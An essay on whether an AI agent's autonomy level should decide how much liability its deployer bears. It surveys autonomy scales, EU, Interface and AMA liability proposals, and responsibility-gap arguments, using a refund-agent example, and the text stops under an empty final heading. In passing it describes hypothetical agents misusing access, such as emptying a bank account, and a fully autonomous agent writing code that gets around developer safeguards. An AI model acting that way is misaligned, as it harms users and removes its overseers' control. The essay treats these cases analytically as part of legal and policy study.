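# Should an AI System's Autonomy Level Decide How Much Responsibility Its Deployer Bears?

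## What are autonomy levels, and what can a deployer be responsible for?

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale that runs from systems that do nothing without a person's instruction to systems that run with nobody directing or approving them. Engineers have drawn up such scales for underwater robots, cars and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out actions such as sending an email or making a payment. Some authors and lawmakers propose that when a system does harm, its level should help determine how much of the responsibility falls on the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that put it into use. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the levels measure and what "responsibility" means.

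### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving them. Capability is what the system is able to do. Either can vary without the other, although people tend to give more freedom to systems that perform better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. An agent with excellent test scores has low autonomy under this definition if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also gives an example of a very limited agent with high autonomy, which can only call a calculator but runs in the background all day, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised.

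Robotics researchers Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues made a similar distinction earlier, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). They divided "autonomy" into self-sufficiency, how far a machine works without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A Roomba vacuum cleaner needs no help to clean a room, while the far more sophisticated Mars Rover worked under tight control from NASA's engineers.

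The difference between a system's capability and its freedom to act unsupervised matters a good deal for responsibility. Capability is mostly a fact about the software, but a system is free to act unsupervised because somebody gave it permission.

Neither quantity measures how much damage a system can do. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat that separately as "efficacy", the power to affect the surrounding world. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Two agents at the same autonomy level can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they can do.

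### Where the scales come from

Writers usually trace the idea of levels to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. Fully autonomous machines for that work did not exist, and intermediate levels offered some of the same benefit. Most later writers reproduce a condensed ten-step version. At level 1 the human takes every decision and action. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything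 and ignores the human.

Later users have applied this list more broadly than its inventors intended. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level described one decision, not a whole machine or job. They also doubt that the levels form a true order. A computer that only filters the options ranks low, but it may influence the outcome more than one that picks among them if the human has no other way to learn what the options were.

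The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) groups current scales for AI agents by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. It puts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which adapts the six levels of driving automation and runs from no autonomy to full autonomy, in the task-performance group. Feng and colleagues' scale grades the user's role. It is probably the most useful scale for questions of responsibility, because each level describes what a person could do while the agent worked.

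### The five levels, and a refund agent

A retailer might use an AI agent to handle refund requests alongside a customer-service clerk. The agent can read customers' messages, look up orders, write replies and instruct the payment system. In their example of a research task about the economy, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and environment fixed and vary only the user's part. The refund agent can likewise use the same software at all five autonomy levels.

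At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps when asked. The clerk opens each request, checks the order and decides. The agent might summarise the returns policy or draft a reply, but it doesn't send or pay anything until the clerk agrees.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment. The agent might check the delivery records and work out the sum due while the clerk looks at photographs of a broken lamp. If the agent makes a mistake, the clerk finishes the case by hand.

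At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads for longer stretches of work and asks the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control or edit its work directly. The refund agent handles each request from start to finish, and asks the clerk, for example, whether a scuffed shoe counts as faulty.

At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past, needs a credential such as a password, or reaches an action that requires approval. The retailer might require the clerk to approve refunds above $200 and nothing else. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at this level, and a clerk with a long queue of approvals could easily start doing it.

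At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The refund agent, for example, grants and denies refunds all night. Staff can read the log in the morning or shut the agent down, but they cannot influence how it handles any individual case while it runs.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, and the agents that companies set up on them often ran at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrived or a database record changed. For four of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented way to stop the agent. If those products really lack one, their users have less control than users are meant to have even at level 5.

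Feng and colleagues' central claim is that a system's autonomy level is a deliberate design decision and does not simply follow from its capability. That seems right, but they describe it mainly as the developer's decision, and in practice other people make it too. On HubSpot Breeze, one of the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues examined closely, customers configure whether an agent's actions need approval. Actions need approval by default, though agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

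Users also change the autonomy level. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the user must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises in practice. These figures come from one product used mostly by people writing software, and a shop clerk may behave differently. Still, they show that the same software can run under very different degrees of supervision.

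The most important choice in the refund case is which refunds need a clerk's approval, and the retailer makes it. The retailer, whose responsibility is in question, can therefore raise or lower the agent's autonomy level by changing a setting.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer builds the model or the software that turns it into an agent. The deployer puts the system to work and sets its task, permissions and supervision. The user instructs or supervises it. In the example, the developer is a software company, the deployer is the retailer and the user is the clerk. It makes more sense to count the clerk as the user than the customer, because the customer cannot approve the agent's actions or switch it off, and is the person most likely to suffer from its mistakes. However, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which might seem to include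 a customer who writes in about a broken lamp.

Legislators make similar distinctions, but define the roles slightly differently. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who lets an agent do the household shopping is therefore not a deployer under the Act, although they have deployed the agent in the ordinary sense. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) reports that Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents distinguishes between developers, deployers, operators and end users.

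One firm can fill several of these roles. A retailer that builds its own refund agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A sole trader who sets up an agent and also watches over it is both deployer and user. A firm can also take on a second role unintentionally. The law firm Shoosmiths notes in *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain* that a company that substantially modifies a system and then uses it counts as both provider and deployer. Under *Recital 83* of the Act, a firm with more than one role must meet the duties of all of them.

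When the roles belong to different firms, each firm has only some of the relevant information. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a $400 refund that the retailer owes. To call the retailer "responsible" could mean four different things.

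Saying that the retailer is responsible could mean that it caused the refusal. This is the weakest sense, and it applies to many parties: the retailer installed the agent, the software company built it, and perhaps the clerk let the case go by. It could also mean that the retailer deserves blame, which most people think requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of the danger. A third meaning is that the retailer is liable, so it has a legal duty to answer for the harm, usually by paying. Finally, responsibility could refer to duties that applied before anything went wrong, such as testing the agent, limiting what it may do and reading its logs. A retailer can breach these duties even if nobody is harmed, and fulfilling them all does not guarantee that no customer will lose money.

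A deployer is often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If the retailer tested the agent carefully but an unusual phrase in the customer's message triggered the refusal, then the retailer helped cause it, deserves little or no blame, and may still have to pay. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives an example in which an agent makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have declined to give the agent purchasing authority, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case, someone who could not reasonably have prevented the mistake is held responsible.

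Liability itself comes in several kinds. Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care; the customer would have to show, for instance, that the retailer switched on level 5 without testing the agent first. Strict liability removes that requirement, so that a party pays even if it took every sensible precaution. Product liability falls on those who make or supply a defective product, which here points mainly at the software company, and in many countries the injured person has to prove the defect but not the maker's carelessness. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless act at work. (The retailer also owes the $400 under its contract of sale, whoever or whatever refused it. The other kinds of liability matter more when the harm goes beyond the price, for example if the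 agent sends the customer's money and home address to a stranger.)

Oddly, vicarious liability applies more readily at level 1 than at level 5. At level 1, if the clerk carelessly misreads an order, the retailer is liable for the clerk's mistake. At level 5, no clerk handles the case and software is not an employee, so the customer can rely on vicarious liability only if a court or legislature agrees to treat the agent as if it were one.

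### Four possible rules

What should the level do to the deployer's share? There are four simple answers.

Under a falling rule, the deployer's responsibility shrinks as the autonomy level rises. The retailer is fully responsible when the clerk decides each refund, but much less responsible when the agent runs alone. The rationale is that the retailer had little control over the particular refusal. The rest of the responsibility falls on the software company, or possibly on nobody.

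A rising rule instead increases the deployer's responsibility as the system's autonomy increases. The argument is that the retailer chose to take the clerk out of the process, so it should answer for more. It might be liable only for negligence at the lower levels and face strict liability at level 5.

Under a flat rule, the autonomy level makes no difference, so the customer has the same claim whether a clerk or an unsupervised AI agent refused the refund. A court could still ask whether the retailer's supervision was reasonable, but the autonomy level would not settle that question.

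A threshold rule moves responsibility from one party to another at a single point on the scale. For example, the retailer might be responsible up to level 4 and the software company from level 5. A rule like this seems natural for the driving levels, because at some point on that scale the human stops driving.

The rule doesn't have to be the same for every sense of responsibility. As the clerk becomes less involved, the retailer's blame for one wrong refusal could fall, while its duty to test and monitor the agent rises and its liability to the customer stays the same.

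## Who has proposed tying responsibility to the autonomy level, and in which direction?

The published proposals don't fit the four rules neatly, mainly because few of them are about the deployer. The European Parliament wanted whoever trained a robot to bear more responsibility. Two policy researchers would move responsibility from an agent's user to its developer, and American doctors want to move it from themselves to the software company. A retailer that uses a refund agent has to work out which of these parties it resembles to tell whether its share of responsibility would rise or fall.

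### More responsibility for the trainer

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on liability for robots. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

Members worried that some victims would have nobody to sue. Existing law worked when a court could trace a robot's harmful act to a particular person, such as the manufacturer or owner, who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learned from experience might do things that none of these people had foreseen. Members argued in the resolution's preamble that the more autonomous robots became, the less sense it made to treat them as simple tools.

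Paragraph 56 proposes that once a court has identified the parties who bear ultimate responsibility, their liability should be proportional to the instructions the robot received and to its degree of autonomy. The greater the robot's autonomy or ability to learn, and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be".

This rising rule applies to the trainer. With a modern AI agent, the trainer is mainly the company that trained the underlying model, though the retailer might also count if it trained the agent further on its own past refund decisions. Paragraph 56 has no separate rule for a business that simply bought a robot and put it to work. If the parties are dividing a fixed total of responsibility, a larger share for the trainer leaves less for everyone else, so the deployer would face a falling rule, although the Parliament did not say this explicitly.

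The European Parliament also meant something different by "autonomy". It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, and said the degree depended on how the robot had been designed to interact with its surroundings. That definition is closer to capability than to permission. A retailer that lets its agent pay refunds above $200 without asking the clerk changes the agent's permissions but not its design, so the agent's autonomy in the Parliament's sense might stay the same.

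Paragraph 56 makes the trainer more responsible for a robot with a greater ability to learn. It also says courts should not confuse skills that came from training with skills the robot picked up by itself when they decide who is responsible for harmful behaviour. These two provisions are hard to reconcile, because the robots with the greatest ability to learn will presumably pick up the most by themselves. One could still hold the trainer responsible for releasing a robot that was likely to learn bad habits, but the resolution doesn't make that argument. It also doesn't contain any levels or a formula for "proportional".

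The resolution also asked the Commission to consider several other ideas, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for uninsured harm. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund might get limited liability in return. The most famous idea was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", who would have to make good the damage they caused. This would have been a threshold rule that made a robot itself responsible once it was sophisticated enough. The resolution proposed this only as an option for study, and under paragraph 56 a human had to be responsible, at least for the time being.

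None of this was binding, and the Commission never turned paragraph 56 into a legislative proposal. Its 2022 draft AI liability directive, which it withdrew in 2025, dealt mainly with evidence and the burden of proof. The idea that a trainer's liability should grow in proportion to a robot's autonomy has therefore never been tested in an actual case.

### From the user to the developer

Julia Smakman and Lisa Soder have made the fullest proposal for AI agents. In the workshop paper *Levels of Autonomy*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) suggested an "autonomy scale" to help structure legal arguments about harm. Smakman and Soder then developed the idea in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from Interface, a European technology policy think tank. They modeled their proposal on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, from which they took the principle that liability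 should follow control.

An agent's place on their five-level scale depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and websites. Agents at levels 1 and 2 perform narrow tasks under substantial oversight. Agents at levels 3 and 4 make more of the decisions, but people keep some explicit points of control, such as approving a payment. A level 4 agent might also need approval for its plans, or have access to only certain websites. Agents at level 5 pursue open-ended goals with broad access, and people have little opportunity to step in.

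Under this proposal, the user bears most of the liability at the bottom of the autonomy scale. As the level rises, the user's share falls and the developer's grows, because a user who cannot control an agent can do little to prevent harm.

Smakman and Soder expect the scale to help courts apply the ordinary law of negligence, because it shows how many chances a user had to take care. A person who approves each step has many, while one who can only switch the agent on has few. They also think developers might prefer to sell agents at level 3 or 4, with approval steps built in, if the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard. But a developer might reduce its liability by adding an approval button that users press without checking what they are approving. The Interface brief partly addresses this by asking developers for safeguards where human oversight is likely to fall short.

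The Interface brief is less clear about where responsibility shifts from users to developers. According to its summary, the shift begins at levels 3 and 4. In the main text, users are still "in charge" at levels 1 to 3, and liability moves away from them at levels 4 and 5. Another passage contrasts the standard of care at levels 1 and 2 with the standard at levels 4 and 5, leaving out level 3. Smakman and Soder offer the scale as a source of rules of thumb, and a gradual shift has no exact starting point, so the difference may not have seemed important to them. But it would matter in court if, for example, a level 3 refund agent paid a fraudster and the clerk failed to notice. Under the main text, the loss would fall mostly on the user, whereas under the summary the developer might already owe part of it.

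Smakman and Soder would reserve strict liability for activities that stay dangerous even when everyone takes proper care. They doubt that agents at levels 1 to 3 are dangerous enough to qualify. They think a level 4 agent might be, depending on how well its built-in checks work, and that a level 5 agent "may meet this threshold of risk".

They don't specify in that passage who would pay. Their examples of strict liability are a dog that bites someone despite its owner's precautions and a chemical plant that injures people in nearby villages. In both cases, whoever keeps or runs the dangerous thing is liable, not the breeder or the plant's builder. By analogy, the deployer would be strictly liable for a level 5 agent. That would sharply increase the deployer's liability at the level where the rest of the proposal does most to relieve the user. If the developer pays instead, strict liability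 would reinforce the proposal's general shift of responsibility away from the user.

### The authors' own doubts

Smakman and Soder warn that if less control always meant less liability, the user of a level 5 agent would be largely safe from lawsuits, and people might deploy such agents carelessly because they believed themselves "off the hook". They therefore want users to keep a duty to choose an agent carefully and to oversee it. They conclude in the Interface brief that the law should reduce the user's liability gradually but never remove it completely.

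This concession changes the proposal a lot. A user at level 5 may have no influence over any particular action the agent takes, but they alone decide to deploy it. If the law treats that decision separately, the argument from lost control doesn't apply to it. Deploying an agent that nobody will supervise arguably calls for more care than deploying one that asks permission at every step.

The comparison with cars also has limits, as Interface acknowledges. Self-driving cars threaten life directly but work in a fairly bounded setting, whereas a general-purpose agent might do almost anything online. When Smakman and Soder wrote, no self-driving cars of the kind the Act covers were on British roads, so there was little evidence that its liability rules worked. The UK authorities must also authorise a car before anyone can use it in self-driving mode. The car's user can rely on that approval,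 but an AI agent's user has nothing similar. Smakman and Soder infer that the agent's user has to take more care in choosing it, and that the developer has to provide better information about its safety.

They also admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure an agent's level. A test would have to account for the agent's tools, the restrictions on its use and how people work with it, as well as its abilities. Their three criteria can also conflict. A refund agent that runs all night without supervision is highly autonomous in terms of control, but its task is narrow and it might have access to only one shop's systems.

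Insurance might make some of this uncertainty easier to manage. Interface suggests a scheme in which the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from the responsible party. The customer would not have to wait while the companies argued over whether the agent had been at level 3 or level 4. The companies would still have to resolve that dispute eventually, and the price of the insurance would depend on which side usually won.

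### Which side is the deployer on?

In their Interface brief, Smakman and Soder sort everyone involved into developers and users, with no separate category for deployers. Developers include the companies that build the base model, those that supply the "scaffolding" (the software that connects a model to tools such as a web browser), and anyone else who shapes what the agent can do. Smakman and Soder would often hold developers jointly responsible, so that a victim doesn't have to find out which of them made the mistake.

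Suppose one retailer subscribes to a ready-made refund agent and only switches it on. It is a user, so its liability falls as the agent's autonomy level rises. A second retailer takes a general-purpose agent, writes its instructions and connects it to the payment system. This retailer has shaped what the agent can do, so it looks like a developer, whose liability rises with the level. The summary of the brief supports this reading, because it mentions "integrators" alongside developers. On this reading, the two retailers' liability would move in opposite directions even if their agents were at the same level and made the same mistake.

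If a retailer that counts as a user removes the clerk from the process, moving the agent from level 4 to level 5, it has less control over each refund. Under a simple rule that reduces responsibility as autonomy rises, the retailer would then bear less responsibility, which is a strange reward for removing a safeguard. Smakman and Soder's continuing duty of care is meant to prevent this, but the duty would have to be fairly demanding to cancel out the benefit.

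Unequal bargaining power is a reason to sympathize with deployers, and it applies as much at level 1 as at higher autonomy levels. Large developers can use their stronger position to write contracts that push legal burdens onto the firms that buy from them, which Interface describes as often unjust. A small shop, for example, may have had no real say in how its refund agent works.

### Not building the top level

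Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reach a more drastic conclusion from a similar scale, which Smakman and Soder later drew on in part. Its five levels describe how far the AI model determines what a computer program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer has written, and at the third it chooses which tool to use and what information to give it. At the fourth, a "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can use only the functions people have supplied. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code.

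Mitchell and colleagues note who is in control at each level of autonomy: the human at the lowest, human and system together in the middle, and the system alone at the highest. They reviewed research and product marketing to see how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including efficiency, privacy and safety. They found both benefits and risks for efficiency, but judged that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control. For instance, an agent given access to a bank account to do the shopping could also empty the account.

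Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, the top level of their scale, and that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risks and benefits. At the first four levels, developers control the code available to the agent, so they can build in protections such as blocking contact with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code, so it may find a way around those protections.

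The researchers identified possible harms by reasoning and did not measure how often agents at different levels cause them. Their statement that full autonomy has no clear benefit also fits poorly with their analysis, which finds that several benefits grow with autonomy. People now use agents every day to write and run code, and evidently find them useful.

The top level of Feng and colleagues' scale also differs from that of other scales. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs seems to belong at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale even if its user approves every action, but that constant approval gives it a low level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The overnight refund agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but level 4 on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because it uses only functions that people have given it. A law that attached consequences to "level 5" would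 have to specify which scale it used.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers may build agents up to the fourth level of autonomy but must not build the fifth. This duty applies before any harm occurs, and they do not discuss who should pay for harm afterwards. Their reasoning still bears on liability, because they describe users as ceding control to the agent, which is a choice. Smakman and Soder treat the user's lack of control as a reason to reduce the user's liability, but the decision to give up control could equally be a reason to increase it. Much of the disagreement between rules that lower responsibility as autonomy rises and rules that raise it is about which of these facts should count for more.

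### Autonomous diagnosis

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has an older policy with a clearer dividing line, adopted in 2019 and reaffirmed several times since. The AMA's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a resolution on a related subject, reprints it. The policy's general principle is that whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm should have an incentive, through liability, to do so. For autonomous systems used in screening, diagnosis or treatment, the AMA thinks this is the developer. Developers "must accept this liability" when the system fails or misdiagnoses, for example by carrying medical liability insurance and accepting the liability in their contracts. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported the policy as an attempt to make developers liable for such errors instead of physicians.

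The AMA's policy sets a threshold rule, under which responsibility moves to the developer once a system is autonomous. The physician in this arrangement is usually the user, and the deployer is the hospital or clinic, which comes under a different part of the policy. If a person or institution requires the use of an AI system, and the requirement prevents others from reducing the risk, the AMA wants that person or institution to bear all the applicable liability. This is a flat rule that applies to a simple tool as much as to an autonomous system. A further policy from 2024 protects physicians who neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a system's safety, regardless of its autonomy level.

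The policy doesn't define "autonomous", but the AMA has defined it for another purpose. American doctors report their services using CPT codes, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI software into three classes so that the codes describe it consistently. Assistive software supplies relevant data without calculating a new measure or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software produces a measure, such as a risk score, but leaves the interpretation to someone else. Autonomous software interprets the data with no clinician involved at the time. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), an earlier version, gives retinal imaging as an example of the autonomous class.

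The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician decides whether to follow the recommendation. At level II, clinicians get a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At level III, the software starts managing the patient's condition automatically and continues unless a clinician intervenes, although clinicians must still review the software's performance.

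These classes are in regular use. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes classified under them, in fields such as cardiology and insulin dosing, and describes a 2026 revision that drew clearer boundaries between the classes. But the classes don't assign liability, and the liability policy predates them. If a court combined the two, responsibility would move to the developer at autonomous level I, where a clinician still makes the final decision on every recommendation. That seems too early, because a doctor who accepts an obviously wrong recommendation has also made a mistake. The policy may allow for this, because it covers only liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis".

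The AMA has an interest in the answer, since its members would otherwise be sued. Its principle is still reasonable, but it doesn't always make the developer responsible. The company that built a retinal imaging system knows its error rate far better than a family doctor does. But if a hospital uses the system on patients unlike any in the company's tests, the hospital may have been able to prevent the harm most easily.

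The AMA has recently given deployers more attention. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that a new AMA framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can oblige the hospital to cover the vendor's losses. Such clauses are a problem for any proposal of this kind, because a law that makes the developer pay the patient achieves little if the hospital then has to reimburse the developer.

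Like Mitchell and colleagues, the AMA would prefer to limit autonomy in the first place. Its policies announced in 2026 state that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. Under a separate AMA framework for agents, which Bruce also reported on, AI can be given clinical authority only when evidence supports it.

### The proposals compared

None of these proposals directly sets a deployer's liability according to the autonomy level. In most cases the effect on the deployer depends on whether it also counts as a trainer, developer or user.

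| Proposal | Whose responsibility changes | Direction as autonomy rises | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, paragraph 56 | The robot's trainer | Rising | Training shapes what the robot does |
| European Parliament, electronic persons (an option for study) | The robot itself | Threshold, at the most sophisticated robots | Courts may be unable to trace the harm to a person |
| Interface, general shift | The user | Falling, but never to zero | The user has less control |
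| Interface, general shift | The developer, including suppliers of agent software | Rising | The developer is better placed to prevent harm |
| Interface, strict liability | Not specified | Threshold, at level 5 and perhaps level 4 | The danger may remain even when people take care |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The developer, through a duty not to build | Threshold, at the top level | Risks grow as people give up control |
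| AMA, autonomous systems | The developer, in place of the physician | Threshold, where a system becomes autonomous | The developer is best placed to manage the risk |
| AMA, required use | Whoever requires the system's use, such as a hospital | Flat | The requirement stops others from reducing the risk |

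## Does greater autonomy make a deployer less blameworthy?

Smakman and Soder's case for reducing the user's liability rests on the user's lack of control, as do most arguments for a falling rule. The idea is much older than AI. People don't normally blame a driver who has a first, unexpected seizure at the wheel, because the driver could not control the car. They also don't normally blame a host who serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy nobody had mentioned, because the host didn't know about the danger. Philosophers call these requirements the control condition and the knowledge condition for blame, and most accept some version of both.

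The two conditions lead to a short argument about autonomous systems:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only to the extent that they could control and foresee what happened.
2. The more autonomous a system is, the less its deployer can control and foresee what it does.
3. Therefore, the more autonomous a system is, the less blame its deployer deserves for the harm it does.

If this is right, the falling rule is correct for blame. A retailer that wrongly refuses a customer a $400 refund would deserve plenty of blame at level 1, where a clerk decides, and very little at level 5, where the agent decides. It is hard to deny that blame requires some control and foresight. But the argument doesn't specify whether the retailer must have controlled and foreseen this particular refusal or the risk of leaving the agent to work alone.

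### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known version of the argument. Normally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer. The operating manual transfers control to the operator by explaining what the machine will do.

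A machine that keeps learning in use can develop behaviour that its manual could not have described. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and calls cases like this a responsibility gap.

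The lift is unpredictable because it learns, and an autonomy level doesn't measure learning. The deployer of Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent knows what it will do. An agent at level 1 might write surprising replies, but the clerk reads them before they go out. A higher level reduces the deployer's control over individual actions, but it makes harm harder to foresee only if the system was already hard to predict.

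A deployer that can't predict an agent's individual errors may still know how often they occur. A retailer whose agent has handled 10,000 refund requests might know that it got about 50 wrong, but not which customers the next errors will affect. From that error rate, the retailer can estimate how large a risk it is taking with its customers' money, which is most of what it needs to know to decide whether to take it. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road isn't excused by not knowing which car they will hit. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss this kind of knowledge in a footnote, on the grounds that a statistic about how many lifts run well is no guarantee against errors.

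Matthias also thinks that society cannot realistically give up learning machines, because some tasks are too fast or too complicated for people to supervise. No human could direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time. This might excuse an operator who had no safer way to do the job, but the retailer had a clerk who could have done it.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons and were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict all its choices. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. That leaves the deployer, the commanding officer who sent it into battle.

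Armies already hold an officer responsible when artillery shells land off target, because the officer accepted that risk by ordering the strike. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if an aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the aircraft's autonomy increases. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough decisions themselves that their commanders don't fully control them, but who are not mature enough to be morally responsible for what they do.

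This is the clearest statement of the falling rule for blame, but Sparrow does not use it to excuse deployers. He concludes that using such weapons at all would be wrong, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in a just war. An officer who used one would therefore be acting wrongly, even if it were unfair to blame that officer for each killing. The comparison with child soldiers supports this, since people who doubt that a commander controlled what a particular child did still condemn the commander for sending children to fight.

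Sparrow's definition of "autonomy" is also much more demanding than the one used in an autonomy scale. A fully autonomous agent, in his sense, acts for ends that it has in some way chosen for itself. At level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent only has to work without anyone's approval. The overnight refund agent applies the retailer's returns policy to the retailer's customers. Unless the agent has aims of its own, the retailer is more like the officer who fires artillery, whom Sparrow is willing to hold responsible.

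### The earlier choice

A very drunk driver may have no more control over a car than someone having a seizure. People blame the drunk driver anyway, because the driver chose to drink and knew what might happen. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to an earlier time when the person had control and could foresee the danger.

Suppose the retailer moved its agent from level 4 to level 5 on Monday without testing it, and the agent refused the $400 refund at 3 a.m. on Thursday. On Thursday nobody at the company could have prevented the refusal, but on Monday the retailer could have tested the agent or kept requiring the clerk's approval for large sums. On the tracing view, blame requires control, but the deployer need not have had it at the moment of the harm. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings,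 but sets this aside as "a different point". For a deployer, this kind of earlier decision is nearly all that matters, because a deployer is someone who puts a system to work.

An obvious objection is that the later harm may not have been foreseeable on Monday either. Suppose the retailer did test the agent on 5,000 old requests, and it made very few mistakes. Eight months later, a courier company rewords its delivery notices, and the agent starts to treat "left with a neighbour" as proof that the customer received the parcel. Tracing fails if blame requires the retailer to have foreseen this particular mistake, but it succeeds too easily if the retailer only had to foresee that the agent would sometimes be wrong, because everyone who deploys an agent or employs a clerk knows that some mistakes will happen.

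A sensible answer lies in between. The retailer should have been able to foresee roughly this kind of harm and recognize that the risk was higher than it ought to accept. Wrong refusals are a typical mistake for a refund agent. Even without predicting the courier's new wording, the retailer could have known that something would change eventually and that someone should check a sample of decisions. If nobody looked at the log for eight months, the retailer deserves blame. A retailer that checked every week and corrected the problem within days deserves little or none, even though its agent was also at level 5. Such problems also become easier to foresee as they recur, so the first retailer to have this one has a better excuse than the fiftieth.

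Luck complicates tracing, because two retailers might skip the same tests and only one of their agents might harm a customer. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that, since all users of automated cars impose the same risk, it is unfair to single out those whose cars happen to hit someone. They would make users collectively responsible, through a tax or compulsory insurance. That could be a fair way to pay victims, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves blame. Both retailers were careless to skip the tests, and each deserves blame for that whether or not its agent harmed anyone.

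In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. A director of the retailer might sign something similar. Customers would then know whom to complain to, and perhaps whom to ask for money. It is less clear that signing could make the director blameworthy. A parent who pays for a window that a child broke does not become guilty of breaking it.

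### The retailer as supervisor

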